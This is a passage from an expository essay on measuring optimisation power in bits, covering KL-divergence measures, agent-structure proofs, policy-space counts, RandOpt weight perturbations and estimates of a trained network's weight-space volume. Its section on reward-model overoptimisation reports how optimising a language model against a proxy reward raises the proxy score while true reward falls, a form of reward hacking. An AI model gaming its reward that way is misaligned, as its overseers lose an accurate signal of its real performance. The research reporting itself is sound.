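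Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the properties they wanted in a measure. It should vary continuously with its inputs and not depend on the unit or zero point of utility. It should be zero if expected utility has not changed and rise whenever expected utility rises. An optimiser that tosses a coin to choose between two actions should get the average of the two actions' scores.

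They proved that every measure with these properties is expected utility, with its zero at the default average and some choice of unit. The averaging condition means that the measure is the average of some score for individual results, and this average must rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility. By a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the score must then be the original utility function with a different unit and zero point. The reader's standard deviation is one such unit, as long as utility varies under p.

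This does not rule out a useful measure, since some choice of unit might be revealing. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took it as moderately strong evidence that they would have to drop one of the conditions. A commenter questioned the conditions, asking why, for someone who wants to maximise income, robbing a person at gunpoint and escaping should count as less optimisation than doing a menial job just because it may bring in less. The reply was that one may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. The two sides seem to disagree because the commenter cares about how difficult a result is to achieve, while the conditions concern how desirable it is.

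The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. His measure is the size, in KL divergence, of the smallest disturbance that would have raised expected utility at least as much as the optimiser did. An optimiser that changes a great deal but raises expected utility only a little therefore gets a low score.

The order of the two distributions matters here because the published formula averages the log-ratio over the default distribution, not the optimiser's. An optimiser that sets the whole board correctly half the time, and at random otherwise, makes nearly every setting half as likely, so the disturbance is at most one bit. This holds even for a board with a thousand switches, whose perfect setting requires 1,000 bits. The formula's result therefore hardly depends on how small the target is.

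Averaging over the optimiser's distribution fixes this. An average of 15 points on the original board then counts as 3.77 bits, the KL divergence of the exponential tilt. But when performance has heavy tails, an optimiser can reach a very high average with almost no KL divergence, so a large improvement may count as almost no bits.

### Luck

A random setting of the board scores about 1.2 bits on average. If the ranking is continuous, with no ties, a random draw scores more than k bits with probability 2^-k, so its average score is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

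These bits accumulate across tasks, so someone who acts at random on a hundred independent tasks collects 144 bits on average. A total of 144 bits is unsurprising, since random performers get at least that many about half the time, even though the probability that another random attempt would match or beat such a performer on every task is about 2^-144.

Subtracting 1.44 bits for each task makes the average random score zero, but 63% of random scores are then negative. Comparing the total with the totals of random performers is better. This works only if somebody fixes the list of tasks in advance, since a person who can leave out her failures can look skilled whatever her ability.

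A single result also leaves an optimiser's strength very uncertain. One reader of Armstrong's post proposed modelling an optimiser as drawing random options and keeping the best, then estimating the number of draws from its result. For a result in the top 1/1,024, or 10 bits, the most likely number is about 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26 to about 3,800, a range of more than seven bits. The reader acknowledged that few people want to work with a whole curve of likelihoods instead of one number.

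The number of bits can also exaggerate the evidence that an optimiser exists. Suppose an optimiser would be equally likely to reach any score from 0 to 100 bits. A result of almost exactly 10 bits is then only about 15 times as likely with an optimiser as without one, even though chance alone would do at least as well only once in 1,024 tries. A result of about one bit is 35 times as likely without an optimiser as with one. Calculating these odds requires an advance estimate of how well the optimiser would do, which may be mostly guesswork for an unfamiliar mind.

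### Who gets the credit

When Deep Blue wins a game of chess, do the bits belong to the program or to its programmers?

Suppose an engineer builds a machine that reads wiring diagrams, and it sets a hundred different boards perfectly. Measured against random settings, the results show 2,000 bits of optimisation. If one in 2^60 random machine designs would do the same, the engineer's choice of design shows 60 bits. If the reference distribution p already includes the working machine and its diagrams, the results are certain and show zero bits. Each number is correct for its reference distribution, but adding the engineer's 60 bits to the machine's 2,000 would count part of the same achievement twice.

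Yudkowsky observes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that when people see an obvious program solve many problems, all the solutions together impress them no more than the writing of the program. They are in effect using the 60-bit figure. A universal prior over policies gives a similar result, because a short program keeps the total low however many problems it solves.

Another suggestion was to compare each optimiser with a simpler one instead of with chance, but the gains need not add up. If one system is like choosing the best of N random options, and a second is like choosing the best of M outputs from the first, the second may do much worse than the best of N × M random options. When the first system already produces perfect boards, choosing among them gains nothing.

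The measure also credits an agent for its resources. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then bring about more of what he wants than Einstein could, without being any cleverer. Armstrong noted that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, and accepted this because he wanted to measure a system's power in its actual circumstances.

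To measure ability, one can give the reference the same resources, so that p describes the results of random actions by someone who holds the password or sits on the throne. The idiot's advantage then largely disappears. But one has to decide what counts as part of the optimiser and what counts as its circumstances, and for an AI system it is not obvious where its memory, its tools or the facts it learned in training belong.

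### What is inside the optimiser

Completely different processes can produce the same number of bits. A comment on *Optimization power as divergence from default trajectories* compares an agent that always outputs a string of zeros with one that solves a hard cryptographic puzzle to find its string. Both narrow the possibilities by the same amount, although the second needs far more computation.

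The difference matters to anyone who wants to infer from a system's good performance that it plans. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* tentatively describes an agent as having three parts: a model of the world, a planning module that predicts the results of possible actions, and a representation of values for choosing between those results. Altair and his team want to know how much of this structure a policy must have if it performs well in many environments.

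A look-up table with a response to every possible series of observations can behave exactly like any other policy. It then gets the same score and the same number of bits as that policy, so performance alone cannot distinguish the two. With two possible observations at each step, a table for 20 steps needs about 2.1 million rows, and one for 100 steps needs about 2.5 × 10^30.

Altair's limit on the length of policies is meant to exclude such tables. If a table's behaviour follows a regular pattern, a much shorter policy that encodes the pattern can produce the same behaviour. A reference distribution that favours simple policies has a similar effect. If each extra bit of length halves a policy's probability, a table with millions of bits has negligible probability compared with a program of a few thousand bits that does the same thing.

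However, a short policy does not have to be an agent. The "stay against the left wall" rule for mazes is very short and contains no model of the maze. The hoped-for theorem would give the minimum agent structure a policy must have, given its length, running time and performance. Nobody has proved it, partly because nobody has defined how to measure that structure. Altair accepts that some policies may perform perfectly without any agent structure, and says he would find a proof of this equally exciting.

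He also mentions robustness as a possible filter, since situations eventually arise that a finite table does not list. A later proof makes this precise using a series of ever larger environments, each containing all the smaller ones and each with finitely many starting states and goals. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over all combinations of starting state and goal. Its robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments get larger.

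A look-up table policy has a finite list of inputs and takes one default action for everything else. Only finitely many combinations of starting state and goal appear in its list. For all the others, it does exactly what a policy that always takes the default action would do. Hence

performance of the table ≤ number of listed combinations + performance of the default action.

The first term stays constant as the environment grows, so a policy whose performance grows faster than that of every default action cannot be equivalent to any finite table.

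Suppose each task is to set one switch, and a lamp shows the correct position. A table lists the answers to the first million tasks and otherwise chooses "up", which is right half the time. The table and a policy that reads the lamp both get the first million tasks right, but over ten million tasks the table gets only 5.5 million right, while the policy that reads the lamp gets them all right. The proof would not separate these two policies, because it compares growth rates and ignores constant factors, and both totals grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The inequality itself does separate them, because no table can beat its default action by more than the number of combinations it lists, while the policy that reads the lamp pulls ahead of "always up" without limit.

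The proof assumes that each policy is a finite automaton, so that its structure can be inferred from its behaviour. The automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of internal states, and takes the action assigned to the state it ends in. If only one action had infinitely many inputs leading to it, a table could list all the other inputs and make that action the default. A policy that is not equivalent to a table must therefore have at least two actions with infinitely many inputs each. Any input longer than the number of states makes the automaton revisit a state. So for each of these actions, the automaton must contain a loop that lets arbitrarily long inputs lead to that action.

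The proof's conclusion is that the machine has two distinct loops, but one can be enough. For example, a machine that alternates between two states as it reads can take one action after inputs of even length and the other after inputs of odd length. With one loop or two, the machine uses a pattern that its inputs share instead of treating each one separately.

This does let us infer structure from behaviour, but the structure is very modest. A device that copies a lamp has it, and nobody would say that the device plans. The proof also depends on letting the environments grow without limit. In any finite set of environments, a large enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, so no finite test can establish robustness in this sense.

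## Bits measured in enumerated policy spaces and in trained models

Anyone can count the settings of the twenty-switch board that reach a given score. Researchers have also counted or estimated the share of good policies in a few more realistic spaces. Most do not report the result in bits, but taking a logarithm of the share converts it.

### Every small program for a foraging task

Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, listed every small program for a task that researchers give to people, monkeys, rodents and flies. The animal repeatedly chooses between two ports. One pays out more often than the other, and at each step there is a 5% chance that the two swap roles. The published reward rates fit ports that pay 40% and 10% of the time. (The methods section gives other values, apparently because two parameters have exchanged labels.)

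A policy here is a program with up to five internal states. Each state specifies which port to try, which state follows a reward, and which state follows no reward. The best program with two states stays at a port after a reward and leaves it otherwise. This rule, "win-stay, lose-go", earns a reward on 27.8% of steps. Random choice earns 25%, and an ideal observer with unlimited memory earns 31.6%.

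Ma and Hermundstad call a program good if it does better than win-stay, lose-go, but their counts include that rule itself. The performance level t is therefore the rule's reward rate, 27.8%. The reference distribution p gives every distinct program the same probability. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| States, at most | Distinct programs | Good programs | Share | Required bits |
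|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 2.32 |
| 3 | 129 | 4 | 3.1% | 5.01 |
| 4 | 5,108 | 108 | 2.1% | 5.56 |
| 5 | 268,536 | 4,230 | 1.6% | 5.99 |

Halving a quarter of a million programs six times is therefore enough to guarantee this level, if each halving removes the worst programs. Allowing a fifth state makes the space 53 times larger but adds less than half a bit to the bits needed, because the number of programs that reach this level grows almost as much. Reaching the best five-state program, which earns 30.4%, takes 18.0 bits if no other program equals it.

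The figures depend on how one counts programs. Ma and Hermundstad removed programs that get stuck in some of their states, and they also removed duplicates, such as programs that differ only in the order of their states. Drawing the ports and arrows at random would give a different p. Two of the 64 ways to draw a two-state program are win-stay, lose-go, so the same level would take 5 bits instead of 2.32.

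They also depend on the task. Ma and Hermundstad chose one in which the ideal observer does much better than win-stay, lose-go. If the ports swapped roles more often, the gap in performance between the two would be small, and the set of good programs would shrink sharply.

Good programs are rare, and only 58 of the 4,230 work like a simplified ideal observer, which keeps track of how likely each port is to be the better one. The rest have a structure that simplifying the ideal observer would not produce, and several hundred of them also behave in recognisably different ways. A high score on this task is therefore poor evidence that a program keeps track of beliefs.

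Changing one arrow or one port in a good program tends to produce another good program. Ma and Hermundstad used this in an evolutionary search. In one case, the search found 70% of the good programs after examining 10% of the space, where random sampling would have found about 10%.

### Policies drawn at random

In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) places agents in worlds that are rings of 21 cells. Each cell contains a 0 or a 1, and a fixed rule updates all the cells at every step. An agent sits on one cell, sees that cell and its two neighbours, and can move or change the cell. It scores more when there are more 1s nearby. A policy is a program of 1 to 20 instructions of six kinds, which allows about 4 × 10^15 programs, too many to list.

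He drew 1,900 programs at random, and later 9,500, and ran each for 300 steps. His measure of difficulty, already in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of draws needed for an even chance of finding a policy that scores close enough to the best. In blind trials, an even chance takes about 0.69 × 2^b(t) draws, so his measure is about half a bit below b(t).

The reference distribution favours simple policies twice. Each policy's weight halves with every additional unit of estimated complexity, and the method of generating programs already makes any particular short program far more likely than any particular long one.

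The table gives his difficulties for matching the best score in the sample. The numbers in the first column identify the update rules.

| Rule | Best of 1,900 | Bits | Best of 9,500 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.97 | 4.88 | 0.99 | 5.44 |
| 122 | 0.80 | 8.01 | 0.82 | 8.73 |
| 164 | 0.50 | 8.81 | 0.50 | 10.54 |
| 110 | 0.74 | 8.90 | 0.81 | 12.42 |

In the larger sample, the target share is about one policy in 63 for rule 184 and about one in 7,900 for rule 110.

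The measured difficulty of Rule 110 rises by 3.5 bits when the sample grows, mostly because the standard changes. The larger sample contained a better policy, which raised the best score from 0.74 to 0.81. Hernández-Orallo also measured the difficulty of getting three-quarters of the way from the average score to the best. In the larger sample, that level is a score of about 0.75, and its difficulty is 8.87 bits. The smaller sample gave 8.90 bits for a score of 0.74, so the two samples give nearly the same difficulty for nearly the same score.

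Rule 164 is less reassuring because its difficulty rose by 1.7 bits while its best score stayed at 0.50, to two decimal places. When only one or two policies in a sample reach a level, chance can easily shift the estimate by a bit or more.

He also tested agents that took random actions instead of following a random program. Their scores lay close together, while the programs' scores spread widely, with clusters near 0, 0.5 and 1 under rule 184. Short programs fairly often repeat one useful action pattern for 300 steps, but random actions almost never do. The same high score would therefore count as far more bits if random actions were the reference distribution.

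### Random changes to a pretrained model

For a neural network, a policy is one setting of all its weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) uses small random changes to a trained model's weights as its reference distribution, instead of the more obvious choice, the random weights from which training starts. The study took language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, already trained on large amounts of text, added a small random number to every weight, and tested the altered models on mathematics and other tasks.

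They define the *solution density*, δ(m), as the probability that such a change raises a model's score by at least m. This is p(G) under another name. The reference distribution p is the cloud of altered models, the performance level t is the original score plus m, and

b(t) = −log₂ δ(m).

The density rose with model size at every margin tested. On some tasks most random changes improved the score, so an improvement took less than one bit. A density near one half means little when the margin is zero, because changes with no real effect would raise the measured score about half the time by luck. The result is more impressive at larger margins, such as five percentage points.

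Gan and Isola point to other work suggesting that only a few directions of change matter for any one task, which could explain why random changes to billions of weights sometimes help. If performance depended on a single direction, half of all random changes would move the model the right way along it, however many weights it had.

They turned the finding into a training method called RandOpt. It makes N randomly altered copies of the model, scores each on a small set of training problems, keeps the best K and decides every answer by a vote among them. Keeping 50 of 5,000 copies keeps 1%, which is 6.64 halvings. Scoring 18 on the board also takes about 5,000 blind trials on average.

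RandOpt matched or beat standard training methods in most comparisons that used equal training computation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 58.8% to 76.4%, and that of a model with 3 billion from 79.8% to 87.1%.

The halvings do not account for all of this gain. Picking the single best of 5,000 copies is a narrower selection, of up to 12.3 bits, but that copy performs substantially worse than a vote among the best 50. The vote produces a system that was not among the 5,000 policies. Voting over many answers also improves the standard methods.

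Much of the gain also came from fixing the format of answers. In the GSM8K results for the 3-billion-weight model, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. The benchmark score defines the target set, so a change that only fixes the format counts as much as one that improves the reasoning.

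The altered models were mostly specialists. A change that helped with one task often hurt another, especially in larger models. Improving on several unrelated tasks at once therefore takes roughly the sum of the bits needed for each alone.

*Iterative RandOpt* (Gan and Isola, July 2026), a follow-up, repeats the selection. After each round, Gan and Isola train one model to imitate the best copies' solutions, then make random changes to that model. Four rounds brought a 7-billion-weight model to 92.87% on GSM8K, while an evolutionary method using the same amount of computation levelled off just below 89%. As with the lights on the board, the numbers of trials add up instead of multiplying, because each round starts from a better reference distribution.

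### Drawing a trained network from random weights

RandOpt achieves almost nothing when it starts from random weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give an idea of the number of bits that would be necessary. Their example is Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that a random draw from its starting distribution would behave like the trained model with probability

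1 / 10^360,000,000.

This is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. "Behave like" means the two models' predictions differ by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average.

To get the estimate, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the predictions differ by more than the limit. They repeat this for many directions and use the distances to calculate the surrounding region's probability under the starting distribution. Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of distance, so with 31 million dimensions a slightly longer distance gives a far larger volume.

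This makes it very easy to miss most of the region. Nearly all the volume lies along a few rare directions in which the weights can change a lot with little effect, and random directions seldom come close to them. Scherlis and Belrose use information that the training algorithm already collects to search more often in promising directions. This raised their estimates of the volume, but they don't know how far the estimates still are from the true value.

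The true number of bits for this region may be much lower than 1.2 billion but is very unlikely to be noticeably higher. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. An overestimate by a factor of 2^100 is therefore practically impossible, and it would make the estimate only 100 bits too low.

Another reason to treat the figure as an upper limit on b(t) is that the region contains only weights close to one trained model. The target set for "predicts text at least this well" would also contain every other network that does so, including ones that work quite differently. Nobody knows how much these networks add to the size of the set.

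The figure also depends on the limit of 0.01 nats. The measured volume grew roughly as the limit to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. Quadrupling the limit therefore lowers the figure by about one bit per weight, or 31 million bits, which is less than 3% of the total.

More bits did not always mean better performance. Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers, one of which they had deliberately trained to fit its training data but do badly on held-out images. This classifier generalised worse, yet by the end of training it occupied the smaller region. A random draw would therefore be less likely to produce it, which means that it took more bits to reach.

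Pythia's 1.2 billion bits and RandOpt's 6.64 halvings refer to different models and different standards, so their ratio means little. But the main reason for the gap is the reference distribution. Let N be the region around a pretrained model, G the weights in that region that also do well on some task, and p₀ the distribution of random starting weights. Then

−log₂ p₀(G) = −log₂ p₀(N) − log₂ (p₀(G) / p₀(N)).

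The first term on the right is the number of bits needed to find the region, which pretraining has already found, and the second is the number needed to find a good model within it. Gan and Isola measure something close to the second term, because their random changes stay near the pretrained weights.

In a small experiment, they tested how pretraining affects the results of random changes to a network. They made 1,000 random changes to each small network and had each changed version continue a straight line. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect on the predictions, so none came near the line. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and none of the changes improved it.

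The first and third networks both have low solution density, because improvements on either are rare. Solution density counts improvements over the starting score, so it does not distinguish a poor model that is hard to improve from one that is already good. Measuring against a fixed level t would separate the two.

### True reward against KL divergence

The experiments described so far select on the score that matters, or on a small sample of it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens to true performance when selection uses a proxy. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained proxy models on its judgements, optimised a language model against a proxy, and recorded the gold reward.

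With d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the curves they fitted are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the first term is the square-root growth, and the second is the loss caused by the proxy's errors.

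Under these formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The gain from reinforcement learning returns to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. This fits their observation that reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. The same number of bits of KL divergence can therefore give different true performance under the two methods, even with the proxy held fixed.

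When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked similar. Adding a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also describes how often GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers these models' answers. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Discouraging long answers, which such judges tend to favour, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

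None of these curves shows directly how the amount of training data for the proxy limits useful optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), published in September, proposes that performance grows in proportion to

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. As long as K is the smaller of the two, further optimisation helps. Once log M is smaller, it does not. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, for best-of-n as well as for exponential tilting.

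If the formula holds, more data allows very little extra optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons adds one bit to log M. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles log M, which raises the best achievable performance by only 41%. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the limit may not be exactly at K = log M.

A rough argument suggests why a logarithm should appear. The best of M answers drawn from the original model is typically in the top 1/M, which corresponds to log₂ M bits. A proxy trained on those answers has no data on better ones, so an optimiser that applies more than log₂ M bits of selection relies on the proxy's extrapolation.

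The older curves fall after their peak, while this one levels off. The two are compatible if the new formula describes what a careful optimiser can achieve, and an optimiser that keeps going past the peak does worse, by an amount the formula does not predict.

### Language models searching larger spaces

In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) gave language models planning problems of adjustable size. One was the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A program can check whether a step is allowed and score a finished plan, so larger problems need no extra human judgement.

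The number of bits rises quickly as the problem grows. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and if the cities are scattered at random, each trip is equally likely to be the shortest. Finding the shortest trip takes 17.5 bits. With twenty cities, it takes 55.8 bits.

They trained models in two ways. When a solver could quickly find the best completion of a partial plan, they used it to rank the model's possible next steps and rewarded the better ones. When there was no fast solver, they had the model search for complete plans and trained it on the best one found for each problem. During this search they discarded forbidden steps and merged answers that worded the same step differently. They report that training on these problems improved the models' step-by-step choices.

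Their theory uses Fano's inequality to show that a model's chance of finding the best plan is at most (I + 1)/log₂ N, where N is the effective number of possible best plans and I is how many bits of information the model has gathered about which one is best. With ten bits, the limit is 63% for ten cities and 20% for twenty.

It is unclear what would count as a test of this limit, because the positions of the cities already determine the shortest trip. A model given the problem therefore has all the information in the technical sense, and the limit allows it to succeed every time, but it lacks the computation to work out the answer. The inequality is useful only if I counts just what the model's own search has established, and that is difficult to measure.

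Astorga and colleagues do not measure it. They calculate an *effective branching factor* from the success rate. If a search with a budget of B attempts finds a good plan with probability P, they work out the success probability that each attempt would have if all the attempts were independent,

1 − (1 − P)^(1/B),

and take its reciprocal. A search that succeeds half the time with 100 attempts has a branching factor of about 145. They state that this number is only a diagnostic and does not independently estimate the information that the theory requires. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor contradict the limit.

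The branching factor is still a useful measure of required bits. Its logarithm is b(t) with the model's own attempts as the reference distribution, which is 7.2 bits in this example. If training lowers the factor to 36, the model supplies two of the bits that the search previously had to supply.

### How rare an event sampling can measure

An event with probability 2^-b occurs about once in 2^b draws, so a direct count of n draws can measure little more than log2(n) bits. The limit is about 10 bits for a thousand altered models and about 13 for Hernández-Orallo's 9,500 policies, so his 12.42 bits for rule 110 is close to the most he could have measured with that sample. The complete list of 268,536 foraging programs reaches 18 bits, and a billion draws would reach 30.

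Measuring the share accurately takes more random settings, because the relative error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of successes. An error of 10% needs a hundred successes, which for a score of 18 on the board means about half a million random settings. Estimating b takes fewer successes. A 10% error in the share changes b by only 0.14, and even four successes usually give the right value to within about a bit.

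A sample with no successes gives only a lower limit on b. If 3,000 random networks all fail at a task, b is above about 10 bits with 95% confidence. The sample would look the same whether the true value were 20 bits or a billion.

Larger values therefore have to be calculated using assumptions. The Pythia calculation converts distances into volumes, and the over-optimisation calculation extends a fitted curve. Suppose the best-of-n curve peaks at 6 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,100 answers. The formula then predicts that the gain falls back to zero at 24 nats, but checking this directly would require generating about 70 billion answers to every question.

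One can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring a small probability in stages. On the board, 2.07% of all settings score at least 15. Of those, 6.2% score at least 17, and of those, 15.6% score at least 18. Of the settings that score at least 18, one in 211 is perfect. Multiplying the four shares gives one in 1,048,576. A few thousand draws at each stage would be enough for a rough estimate of each share.

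Each stage after the first needs random draws from the policies that passed the previous stage, and these can be hard to get. On the board it is easy to get them by starting from a passing setting and repeatedly flipping switches, rejecting any flip that takes the score too low. In a neural network, the same kind of search may explore one region of good weights and never reach the others. Scherlis and Belrose suggest a similar staged calculation, using a noisy form of training that moves among weights with similar behaviour. It would be much slower than their method, but it could show how far the figure of 1.2 billion bits is from the true value.
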